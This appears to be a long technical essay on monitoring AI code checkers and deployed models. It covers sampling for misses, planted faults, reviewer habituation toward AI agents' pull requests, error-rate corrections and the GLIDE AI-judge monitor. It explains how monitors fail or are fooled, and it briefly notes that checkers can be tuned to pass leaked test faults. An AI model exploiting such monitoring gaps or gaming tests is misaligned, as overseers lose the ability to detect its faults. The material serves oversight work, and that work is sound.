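*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily system for online content that works this way. A machine-learning model gives risky and widely seen items a higher chance of selection, and the prevalence estimate corrects for the unequal chances. A language model, first tested on items with known answers, labels the sample. The same sample supports estimates for many subgroups, which would suit an agent with twelve checkers.

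However, uneven sampling weakens the guarantee when people find no misses. If they check 150 of the 9,000 ordinary functions, up to 2%, or 180, could still be misses. That lowers the recall bound for a component with 90 correct reports from 47% to 33%. A single miss found among the ordinary functions would also add 60 to the estimated number of misses. The team should still check a fair number of the functions it considers safe, especially if it scores risk with the checker's own model, which is likely to give low scores to the same problems it failed to report.

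### Planting faults

A team can avoid searching for misses by inserting faults at known locations in a copy of real code, running the checker, and counting how many of those faults the checker reports. If it finds 30 of 50, recall on those faults is 60%, with an exact 95% interval of 45% to 74%. This interval is much narrower than the one from 300 checks of unreported code, and the method requires no reviewing once the faults exist.

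The narrow range applies only to faults like the planted ones. Engineers tend to plant faults that are easy to think of and confined to one place, and a checker may find these more easily than real bugs that involve several files. Real bugs from the project's history are a better source, and *CR-Bench-v2* built its test on such known defects. These bugs are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones somebody discovered. The underlying model's training data may also have included public bugs and their fixes.

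Planted faults are more useful for detecting a change in recall than for estimating its level. If a team reruns the same 50 faults after every update, their difficulty stays the same, and the paired comparison described for stored cases applies. The team must keep the faults away from anyone who tunes the checker, and out of its prompts and learned rules. Otherwise the checker can improve on the test without finding more real problems.

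### Using what others find

Problems that other people or tools find provide a third kind of evidence. If human reviewers find 100 real problems in code that the checker has also read, and the checker reported 60 of them, its recall on those problems is 60%. Bugs that reach customers are another source, but used alone they make recall look too low, because they exclude every bug that the checker caught before release.

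Capture–recapture extends this comparison to problems that nobody found. Biologists use it to count animals: they mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the checker makes the first catch, n₁ = 180 true reports, and the reviewers make the second, n₂ = 100 problems. The two have m = 60 in common. If the checker found 60% of what the reviewers found, it presumably found 60% of everything, so the total is

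N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 180 × 100 / 60 = 300.

The inference behind "presumably" assumes independence, meaning that the checker is equally likely to find a problem whether or not the reviewers find it. This assumption often fails because some problems are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 150 of the 300 problems are easy and 150 are hard.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
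| Exist | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Checker finds | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| Reviewers find | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Both find, on average | 81 | 3 | 84 |

The overlap is now 84, so the estimated total is 214 and the estimated recall is 84%, although the true recall is still 60%. Making separate estimates for easy and hard problems gives the right answer, but that requires knowing which undiscovered problems are hard.

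Two checkers built on the same language model probably share many weaknesses, so they make a poor pair for this method. A person and a conventional static analyser would be better. The reviewers should work without seeing the checker's comments, since they might otherwise copy its findings or skip problems it already reported. Skipping them makes the overlap too small, so the method overestimates the number of misses. The team also has to decide when two reports describe the same problem, a choice that halved the number of unique findings in the Snyk study.

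### A limit on recall beside the limit on precision

A team that can estimate recall can set a minimum for it as well as for precision. Suppose the minimum recall is 50%, so a checker may miss no more problems than it correctly reports. The stricter checker in the first table has 95% precision, which would pass any reasonable minimum, but its recall of 30% is too low.

If the team required proof that recall is above the minimum, it would end up repairing checkers that work, because a small sample often can't provide that proof. With 180 true reports and 300 checks of unreported code, the 95% lower bound on recall stays at 50% or above only if people find at most one miss. A checker with a true recall of 60% would meet that condition only about 13% of the time.

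Planted faults are a better way to detect a drop in recall. If the team tests the checker on 50 planted faults and investigates when it finds 22 or fewer, a checker with 60% recall triggers a false alarm in 1.6% of tests, while one whose recall has dropped to 30% triggers the alarm in 99%. The team can then use its reviewing time to build up a sample of unreported code over several months and find out whether the planted faults still resemble the faults the checker really misses.

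A single minimum recall for the whole agent would not have prevented the loss of the only race-condition checker in the previous section, because overall recall stayed at 55% without it. Each kind of problem needs its own minimum, which should be higher where a miss does more harm. Meta's policy made a similar distinction when it kept proactive enforcement for the most severe violations.

As with review tools, a better detector can improve both measures at once. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that newer AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

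## Reviewers of AI-written code: when human verdicts drift

Meta attributed part of the rise in its violent-content figures to new training for the people who label posts. Reviewers' standards can also shift without new instructions, because people get used to what they review. A team that assumes its reviewers always apply the same standard may blame a component when only the standard has changed, or miss a fault because the reviewers have become more lenient.

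*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a shift among people who review code written by AI agents like GitHub Copilot and Devin. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these agents' pull requests in public projects. Their 11,429 reviews cover seven months of 2025, and each was an approval, a request for changes or only a comment.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and found that approval rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. When they divided the reviews into ten steps of experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first step to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Over time, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

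Yu and colleagues checked three simpler explanations:

- **Easier changes.** The median size of the agents' pull requests stayed flat, although size is only a rough guide to difficulty.
- **The calendar.** For each reviewer, they fitted a model that predicted approval from both experience and date. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers, and the date made little difference on average. But one person's experience and the date always increase together, so this method can barely separate them.
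- **General leniency.** They collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the time for human code and 30.7% for agents' code. By June the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the agents'.

### Better code or less attention

The third check rules out the possibility that reviewers had become lenient about everything, but not that the agents had improved. Approval rose for agents and not for people, which would also happen if the agents' code got better and reviewers learned to trust it. All the main agents in the study received updates during 2025.

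Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, because better code has fewer faults and would draw fewer comments even if reviewers inspected it just as closely.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found no decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. Their average length stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers wrote fewer comments of much the same kind, which is at least as consistent with better code as with fading attention.

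The drop in comments may not be specific to agents' code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted human comments per thousand lines in open-source AI projects. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Some of those other changes surely involved AI too, but the fall is also consistent with reviewers being short of time for all code.

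An experiment can hold the quality of the code constant. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent on six tasks. In some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect that the automatic checks missed, and in others the checks visibly failed. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive, but attention seemed to fade after a single success, which makes habituation plausible. Confidence ratings wouldn't have exposed the problem, because participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where a hidden defect survived.

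What happens to code after it's merged would be better evidence. Using the same collection of pull requests, Kraishan (2026) found in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that developers reverted 12.5% of Copilot's merged changes within 90 days, 14.5% of Devin's and 6.1% of OpenAI Codex's, compared with 11.5% of human changes. If habituated reviewers were letting worse code through, changes approved late in the period should be reverted more often than early ones. Kraishan doesn't break the rates down over time, so this test remains to be done.

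The rise in approval is therefore real in this sample, but its cause is uncertain and it may not hold in other samples. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies based on this collection have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents, repositories and cut-offs they used.

### How a drift hides a degraded checker

If the people who judge the twelve checkers in the running example drifted as much as these reviewers did, and did so out of habit, their acceptance rate would rise by 14.5 points. A degraded checker's rejection rate would then be 10.5% instead of 25%, almost the same as a healthy checker's.

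That comparison is a little too simple, because reviewers in the study could also comment without deciding. Requests for changes are the closest match to rejections, and they halved. The same drop would take a 25% rejection rate to 12.5%. The table shows how long the CUSUM with a limit of 33 would take to signal in each case.

| Situation | Observed rejection rate | Average time to a signal |
|---|---|---|
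| Degraded checker, no drift | 25% | 2.9 weeks |
| Degraded checker, rejections halved | 12.5% | 71 weeks |
| Degraded checker, rejections down 14.5 points | 10.5% | 277 weeks |
| Healthy checker, no drift | 10% | 414 weeks |

Reviewers would still notice a sudden fault if it occurred before their verdicts had drifted far. The danger is greatest when a component declines slowly while its reviewers grow used to it.

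The team can detect the drift by pooling verdicts, because it affects every checker that the same people judge. A control chart of all 240 weekly verdicts has a lower limit of 4.2%, whereas the chart for a single checker has no lower limit above zero. If the rejection rate for healthy checkers halved to 5%, the pooled chart would signal after about three weeks on average. An improvement in the underlying model would produce the same signal, so the team would still have to find out which of the two had caused it.

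### Amazon's five rules

Even a reviewer with constant standards can give misleading evidence, depending on which reaction the team counts. Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of reaction at Amazon, where the tool CodeGuru Reviewer automatically posts warnings on proposed changes. They tracked five rules for up to a year. Developers could reply to a warning, and a language model sorted the replies into positive and negative.

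| What the rule warns about | Warnings | Positive replies | Negative replies | Negative share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File streams left open | 1,106 | 226 | 40 | 15% |
| Ignored failures in message-queue batches | 899 | 115 | 25 | 18% |
| Ignored failures in database batches | 1,852 | 198 | 65 | 25% |
| Storage location with no expected owner | 5,086 | 401 | 246 | 38% |
| Web request type not specified | 1,067 | 113 | 12 | 10% |

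Only 14% of the warnings got a usable reply. If the replies were spread over a full year, each rule received between 2 and 12 verdicts a week, fewer than a checker gets in the running example.

The *fix rate* is the share of code reviews with a warning where the warning is gone by the time the code is merged. It measures an immediate reaction, so it favours rules whose warnings are easy to act on. *Developer feedback* measures the opinions of those who reply. *Compliant code* measures how often developers who have had a warning later write code that could have triggered the rule but doesn't. Luo and colleagues hoped this would show whether developers had learned from the rule.

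The first of three hypotheses was that the same developers would get fewer warnings over time until the number levelled off, and this held. The second, that the fix rate is a good long-term measure of a rule's quality, failed because the rates for all five rules soon settled near 20% and no longer distinguished good rules from bad.

The third hypothesis, that compliant code is a good long-term measure, was partly supported. About half of the developers wrote compliant code after their first warning about file streams, database batches or request types, but only about 10% did after their first warning about storage owners, the rule with the worst feedback. Compliance was much higher for the database rule than for the message-queue rule, a difference that didn't appear in the feedback.

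Counting compliant code can overstate how much developers learned, though. Of the 62 developers who worked with file streams a second time, 48 wrote compliant code, but developers entered the study only after breaking the rule. Someone who has always closed three streams in four would enter after failing to close one, and would probably comply the next time without having learned anything. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require a comparison group that got none, and Luo and colleagues don't present their results as statistically significant.

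The study also explains why a finding can be correct even if developers don't fix it. A warning about a weak encryption algorithm may be correct, but if another system expects the same algorithm, changing both can take weeks. A developer may leave the old code alone and choose a better algorithm for the next project. Developers who ignored the warnings about batch failures often said that they handled the errors elsewhere or that the data was short-lived.

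Google's "effective false positives" include all findings that people left alone. But to tell whether a checker has broken, a team needs to know why someone left a finding alone, so it's worth offering "correct, but not now" as a separate answer.

### Verdicts that go missing

Developers who agree with a rule learn to follow it and stop getting warnings, so they stop giving feedback. Suppose a rule warns 100 developers, of whom 80 agree and 20 object, and everyone replies. The rejection rate is 20%. If 60 of those who agree then learn the rule, the next round of warnings reaches 40 people, 20 of whom object. The rejection rate rises to 50% even though the rule is unchanged and is working as intended. A team can avoid this error by tracking the rate only among developers seeing the rule for the first time.

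Acting on a warning can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, using a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians who see a high risk can schedule an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return.

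Suppose the model flags 100 patients, and 60 of them would return if they had no follow-up. Clinicians schedule a follow-up for 80 of the 100, chosen at random, and this prevents half of the returns in that group. The 80 patients then have 24 returns instead of 48, and the other 20 have 12. In total, 36 of the flagged patients return, so the model's precision appears to be 36% when it is 60%. Code reviewers face the same problem if they judge a checker by later failures. When a developer rewrites a function because of a warning, the predicted failure never happens and the warning looks false.

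Looking only at the 20 patients without a follow-up would give the right answer here, 12 out of 20, because follow-ups were assigned at random. In practice, clinicians would give follow-ups to the patients who worried them most, so the rest would be healthier than average. Medical researchers have long known a related problem called verification bias, in which a test result affects who gets the biopsy that could confirm it.

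### Weighting by the chance of review

The usual remedy is to give more weight to verdicts on the kinds of case that people seldom judge. The previous section estimated missed problems on the same principle, using sampling rates the team had chosen. Here the team has to work out how reviewers choose which cases to judge.

Suppose a healthy checker is wrong more often on large code changes than on small ones, and reviewers mostly judge findings on large changes.

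| | Small changes | Large changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in a week | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong findings | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Chance that someone judges a finding | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Verdicts | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Rejections, on average | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Weight of each verdict | 20 | 3.3 | – |
| Weighted rejections | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The raw rejection rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, which is twice the true rate. Each verdict on a small change represents 20 findings, and each verdict on a large change represents 3.3. Weighting the verdicts by these numbers gives 20 rejections out of 200 findings, which is the correct rate of 10%.

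Feng and colleagues build this weighting into a CUSUM by dividing each recorded outcome by the probability of the treatment the patient received. The method requires two conditions. *Positivity* means that every kind of case has some chance of getting each treatment, or here of getting a verdict. *Conditional exchangeability* means that, among cases that look alike in the records, which ones are treated or judged is unrelated to the outcome.

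Positivity fails outright if reviewers judged none of the 160 findings on small changes, and no weight could make up for the gap. It nearly fails if they judged just one. That verdict would count as 160, and the estimated rejection rate would be about 86% if the reviewer rejected the finding and about 6% if they accepted it. Feng and colleagues note that positivity is more likely to fail the more accurate the algorithm is. If clinicians give nearly every high-risk patient a follow-up, almost no such patients are left to show what would have happened without one.

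Exchangeability fails when something the team hasn't recorded affects which findings reviewers judge. The developers in the first section's example were more likely to reply to false reports because those annoyed them. The team then can't calculate the weights, because the chance of a verdict depends on whether the finding is correct, which is what the team is trying to learn.

The weights also go out of date as trust changes. An earlier paper by Feng and colleagues proves that a monitor needs no weights if the selection bias stays constant. But clinicians' trust in an algorithm changes with experience, and according to the paper, too much trust can delay the detection of a fault. Reviewers whose habits change over seven months would also violate the assumption of constant bias.

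In the 2023 simulations, an unweighted monitor was the fastest to signal when the algorithm became worse for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Its speed was partly due to follow-ups, which had already lowered the algorithm's apparent precision. Comparing predicted risks with outcomes within defined groups worked better than weighting. A team can do something similar by keeping separate baselines for small and large code changes, as in the risk-adjusted tests for surgeons.

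A more direct solution is to choose some findings at random and make sure that somebody judges them. The team then knows exactly how likely a finding is to be reviewed. In the running example, ten random findings a week from each checker would take half the current reviewing effort.

### Correcting for known error rates

A fair sample still gives the wrong rate if reviewers make mistakes. Let s be the share of wrong findings that reviewers reject and t the share of correct findings that they accept. If w is the true share of wrong findings, the observed rejection rate is

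R = s × w + (1 − t) × (1 − w).

The first part comes from wrong findings that reviewers catch, and the second from correct findings that they reject by mistake. Solving for w gives

w = (R + t − 1)/(s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method designed for medical tests. The next table applies the first formula to reviewers when they are attentive and after they have become habituated.

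| | Attentive reviewers | Habituated reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings they reject (s) | 80% | 40% |
| Correct findings they accept (t) | 95% | 98% |
| Observed rejection rate, healthy checker (10% wrong) | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Observed rejection rate, degraded checker (25% wrong) | 23.8% | 11.5% |

After the drift, the degraded checker has a lower rejection rate than the healthy one used to have. With the current error rates, the correction recovers the truth:

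(0.115 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.095/0.38 = 25%.

With the old error rates, the correction gives 0.065/0.75, or 8.7%, and the checker looks healthy. The correction's accuracy depends on how well the team knows its reviewers' current error rates.

Dividing by 0.38 also makes any chance error in R more than 2.6 times as large. With 200 verdicts, the standard error is 5.9 points, compared with 3.1 points for reviewers who never err. If the team estimated s and t by testing its reviewers on 50 wrong and 50 correct findings, the standard error would rise to 8.4 points.

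Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false positive rate came from tests on only 32 people without HIV.

Some error rates can be ruled out because the correction formula gives impossible answers for them. Amazon's language model sorted replies with an accuracy of over 80%. If it classified exactly 80% of each kind correctly, even a rule with no negative replies would appear to have 20% negative replies. Three of the five rules had a measured share below 20%, and for the request-type rule the corrected share would be −17%. The model must therefore have recognised at least 90% of positive replies to that rule. The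 correction needs the two error rates separately, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough.

Code reviewers can also be inconsistent about work that a project has already accepted. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four open-source maintainers judge patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged months or years earlier.

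METR divides each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a corrected score of 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, assuming that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the corrected score would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

### Checking the reviewers

A team can measure its reviewers' current error rates by mixing a fixed set of old findings with known answers, unmarked, into ordinary reviewing. Suppose the set includes 20 wrong findings and reviewers normally reject 80% of them. If the team investigates whenever reviewers reject 12 or fewer, it will have a false alarm 3% of the time. If reviewers have drifted to rejecting only 40%, it will detect the change 98% of the time. This takes 20 extra verdicts, as many as one checker gets in a week. The set should also contain correct findings, so that the team can estimate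 t and reviewers can't pass by rejecting everything.

Reviewers may remember the old findings, so the set should be large enough that months pass before anyone sees the same one again. A change in coding conventions can make a stored answer wrong. If the set contains only obvious cases, it may not reveal drift in how people judge borderline ones.

A second person can check the verdicts on current findings by rating the same findings blind. They should see neither the first verdict nor the component's version, as when Google's independent raters judged AutoCommenter's comments. If the two ratings differ, at least one rater is wrong. Both can still be wrong when they agree, because two people who have worked with the same tool for a year may have drifted in the same way, so it helps if the second rater is new to the tool. An AI judge could also give the second rating, though it makes errors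 too.

Assigning findings to reviewers at random keeps differences between reviewers from looking like differences between components. If one person rejects 5% of healthy findings and another rejects 15%, a checker that only the second person judges will look 10 points worse than one that only the first judges. For this reason, METR randomly split one project's patches between its two maintainers. It also tested whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient from one batch to the next and found no sign of either, but with so few patches, the result is consistent with a change of anywhere from −6 to +9 points per batch.

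Random assignment could also settle whether acceptance rises because components improve or because reviewers habituate, which *Habituation at the Gate* leaves open. If new and experienced reviewers get comparable findings in the same weeks, a better component will raise acceptance in both groups, while habituation will raise it only among the experienced. Distinguishing a 10% rejection rate from a 5% one, with false positive and false negative rates of 5%, takes about 600 verdicts from each group, or five weeks of verdicts on all twelve checkers.

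Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody judges too much of one agent's work, and auditing long runs of approvals. The number of consecutive approvals that triggers an audit has to be high, because even careful reviewers will accept 20 findings in a row from a healthy checker 12% of the time. They will accept 45 in a row less than 1% of the time.

Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51% in the next three. Practice may explain some of that gain, but giving feedback takes little effort once a team has findings with known answers.

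## The GLIDE monitor: adding an AI judge to a few human verdicts

A team that is short of human verdicts can ask a language model to score every output. This AI judge costs cents per output, while an expert who has to read a whole agent session often costs several dollars (Martinon, Merad and Raki, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). But an AI judge makes systematic mistakes, and scoring more outputs doesn't remove them. GLIDE, a free Python library by Martinon and colleagues at the Paris firm Emerton Data, uses a few human verdicts to correct for these mistakes.

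GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* works through an example about a customer-support assistant that sometimes hallucinates, or presents invented information as fact. The data are simulated, so the true rate is known. Each week for 50 weeks, an AI judge marks 100 conversations as hallucinated or not, and people check a random 20 of them. The true hallucination rate is 28%, but the judge marks an average of 38% of conversations as hallucinated. Its marks have a correlation of 0.7 with the human verdicts, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The team wants an alarm if the hallucination rate passes 30%.

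Neither the AI judge nor the human verdicts are good enough alone. The judge's verdicts would put the assistant over the limit from the first week, and a rate based on 20 human verdicts has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

### Correcting the judge

Let Y be the human verdict on an output, with 1 for a rejection and 0 for an acceptance, and let f be the judge's score on the same scale. Since Y = f + (Y − f) for every output, the true rejection rate is the judge's average plus the average difference between human and judge. The first part needs no people. The second does, but a sample is enough. If the judge alone scores N outputs, and both a person and the judge score another n, then

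estimate = (average of f over the N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n outputs).

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the second part removes the bias in the first.

Suppose the judge rejects 1,450 of 5,000 findings, or 29%. On 50 other findings, people reject 12 and the judge rejects 14. The judge's rejection rate on those 50 is 4 percentage points higher than people's, so the estimated human rejection rate is 29% − 4% = 25%.

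The two averages come from separate outputs, so their variances add up:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With 5,000 judge scores, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Let a be the share of all outputs that people reject but the judge accepts, and b the share that the judge rejects but people accept. Then Var(Y − f) = a + b − (a − b)². The next table compares two judges on a component with a true rejection rate of 25%.

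| | Close judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| People reject, judge accepts | 1% | 13% |
| Judge rejects, people accept | 5% | 17% |
| Judge's own rejection rate | 29% | 29% |
| Standard error, 50 human verdicts alone | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Standard error with 5,000 judge scores added | 3.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Standard error with the best weight on the judge | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |
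| Human verdicts that would be equally precise | 178 | 53 |

Both judges reject 29% of the findings, so their averages don't show which is better. The judge that closely matches the human verdicts saves the team well over 100 verdicts, while the poor one makes the estimate less precise than the 50 human verdicts alone, because its disagreements with them add more noise than its scores remove.

The remedy is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ wherever they appear in the estimate. GLIDE's *Estimators* gives the weight with the smallest variance:

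λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)).

It is 0.81 for the close judge and 0.23 for the poor one. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge, using the best weight multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N). When judge scores far outnumber human verdicts, n human verdicts are worth about n/(1 − ρ²). For example, 50 verdicts are worth about 67 at a correlation of 0.5, 98 at 0.7 and 263 at 0.9. A judge needs a correlation of about 0.7 to halve the number of human verdicts needed.

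Martinon and colleagues tested a real judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on R-Judge, a set of 568 agent conversations that experts had labelled as safe or risky. The judge labelled about 65.5% of the conversations risky and the experts about 52.5%, and the correlation between their labels was 0.59. Adding the judge's labels to 100 expert labels gave an estimate about as precise as 143 expert labels would give alone. Correcting the judge separately in each of five subject areas, such as finance and programming, raised that number to 157. An interval based on the judge alone was about half as wide as the corrected ones, but its centre was 13 percentage points above the rate from the expert labels.

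The usual interval becomes unreliable when people check few outputs. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels, and GLIDE's documentation suggests 100. Even 50 can be too few when the judge rarely disagrees with people. The close judge disagrees with them on 6% of findings, so 50 checks have a 4.5% chance of containing no disagreements, in which case the correction would appear to have no uncertainty. For samples below 50, Martinon and colleagues advise using one of GLIDE's bootstrap methods, which estimate the uncertainty by resampling the checked outputs. But if those outputs contain no disagreements, the resamples won't either.

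In the running example, people check 20 of each checker's 200 weekly findings. If a judge scored all 200 and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human verdicts, like the close judge's, those 20 verdicts would give as precise an estimate as 57 verdicts without the judge. The three-sigma limit would fall from 30% to 22%. By a normal approximation, a degraded checker would cross the limit after 1.4 weeks on average, compared with 3.4 weeks using the verdicts alone.

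### The alarm rule and its result

GLIDE's monitor makes one corrected estimate a week and averages all the estimates since monitoring began. As GLIDE's *Monitors* explains, it signals when even a cautious lower bound on that running average is above the limit:

running average − u(V)/t > limit.

Here t is the number of weeks, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each week's estimate and the average of the earlier weeks. The allowance u(V) is larger when the weekly estimates vary more or when the team tolerates fewer false alarms. The bound is anytime-valid, like the betting tests used after a model update, so the team can check it every week.

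In the example, the team accepts a 30% chance of ever getting a false alarm, which is lenient. If a team gave each of twelve checkers its own monitor and wanted the same 30% for the whole group, it would have to allow only 2.5% for each monitor.

The first simulated run has no drift. After 50 weeks the running average is 29.9% and the lower bound is 24.8%, so the monitor never signals. A simpler rule that checks a fresh 95% interval every week signals falsely in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. GLIDE attributes these false alarms to repeated checking, but the intervals are probably also too narrow, as expected with only 20 human labels each. A correct 95% interval would lie entirely above the true rate in 2.5% of weeks, or about one week in this run rather than four.

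In the second run, the true rate starts to climb after week 15 and reaches 63% by week 45. The simple rule first signals in week 10, before anything has changed. The monitor signals in week 38.

The alarm comes long after the weekly rate passes 30% in week 18, and by then the rate has reached about 55%. Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history, since the true average since week 1 doesn't pass 30% until week 25. A long good record lengthens the delay, as it does for an SPRT that keeps running. If the rate jumps from 28% to 40% after h good weeks, the average takes another h/5 weeks to reach 30%, which is 3 weeks if h is 15 and 20 weeks if h is 100. The allowance for chance delays the alarm further.

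GLIDE's documentation suggests averaging only recent weeks to address this problem. A team could also restart the monitor at intervals, although each restart brings a new 30% chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM avoids the problem by discarding favourable history, but it will eventually raise a false alarm on any healthy component.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* repeats the exercise on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches, with 40 human checks per batch and a judge correlation of 0.85. With no drift, the monitor almost never raised an alarm, although its settings allowed false alarms in 20% of streams. This is partly because the true rate was 5 points below the limit, but GLIDE also describes the method as conservative. When the rate jumped, the monitor detected the change faster and more reliably with the judge than without it.

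### How much time a judge saves

GLIDE took its monitoring method from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). That paper extended a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) that uses only human labels. Both methods compare the running error rate with the rate before deployment plus a tolerance, rather than with a fixed limit.

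One experiment monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from five benchmarks. At each step the monitor received one question with a known answer and 15 without. A second model answered the questions too, and the monitor provisionally counted the first model as wrong wherever the two differed. From step 200 the researchers added harder questions, and the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The prediction-powered method signalled at about step 500, and the method that used only labels signalled at about step 530.

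The second model therefore cut a delay of 250 steps by only 12%. It answered about 8,000 questions before the alarm to save 30 human labels. A better second model reduced the average alarm time by more.

| Second model | Alarm with full weight on the model | Alarm with an adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | step 492 | step 477 |
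| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

GPT-4.1 shortened the delay by about a third compared with labels alone, but the weakest model at full weight barely shortened it.

One reason for the modest gains is that the corrected estimate can take more extreme values than a human verdict. If the judge marks all 15 unlabelled answers as wrong but accepts the one labelled answer, which is wrong, the estimate for that step is 1 + (1 − 0) = 2, an error rate of 200%. At full weight, the estimate can lie anywhere from −1 to 2. To keep its guarantee against false alarms, the monitor must allow for this wider range, which makes the lower bound more conservative. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces noise enough to offset this effect.

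In an image-recognition experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the pictures. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 with a second model and 800 without. When they used a different measure of error and replaced the second model with the monitored model's own predictions, the alarm came at step 760 instead of 790. The alarm also came somewhat sooner for a simulated radio receiver that used its own predictions. When the second model was inaccurate, the adjusted weight gave about the same delay as labels alone, while full weight could make the alarm come later than it would with no second model.

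### Why the checks must be a random sample

The correction assumes that the judge errs as often on the checked outputs as on the rest. This assumption fails if people check only the findings that the judge rejected, which a team might prefer because those look most suspicious. For the close judge in the table, people would accept 5 of every 29 rejected findings, so the average difference would be −17 points. The estimate would be 29% − 17% = 12%, and a component with a true rejection rate of 25% would look almost healthy. The estimate would be too low because the checks would miss every finding that the judge wrongly accepted, and the team would apply a correction meant for rejected findings to all findings.

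The team can check some outputs more often than others, as long as it decides each output's chance of a check in advance and never sets it to zero. GLIDE then divides each human-minus-judge difference by that chance, the same weighting that corrects for uneven review of large and small code changes. On R-Judge, Martinon and colleagues had people check more of the conversations that the judge was unsure about, which made 100 labels worth 148. That was slightly better than the 143 from a plain random sample but worse than the separate corrections by subject.

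The ratings that developers volunteer don't meet this condition, so to correct a judge, the team has to choose the findings itself and get a verdict on every one it chooses.

### How well judges match developers

Few published studies report how closely an AI judge matches developers on review comments, and the results of one from April 2026 are discouraging. *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice* (Karakaya, Torun and colleagues, 2026) used 2,604 comments by a review bot at Beko, a home-appliance company. Developers there had to give every comment a final status before merging their code, and they marked 67% as fixed and the rest as "won't fix". Three language models judged whether each comment was useful, either with a yes or no or on a scale from 0 to 4, and with two styles of prompt.

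The judges agreed with the developers on between 44% and 62% of the comments. A judge that called every comment useful would have agreed on 67%. The next table covers the more successful prompt style with the 0–4 scale. I calculated its second and fourth columns from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Comments judged useful | Agreement with developers | Agreement expected by chance | Correlation |
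|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 57% | 56% | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 59% | 59% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 62% | 63% | −0.06 |

The correlations are the ρ in the formula for savings, so none of these judges would save a team any human verdicts. The 0–4 scale agreed with developers more often than the yes/no question did. Karakaya and colleagues suggest that the scale handles borderline comments better. A simpler explanation is that they counted any score above 0 as useful, which makes the judge lenient, and a lenient judge agrees with developers more often when they fix two thirds of the comments.

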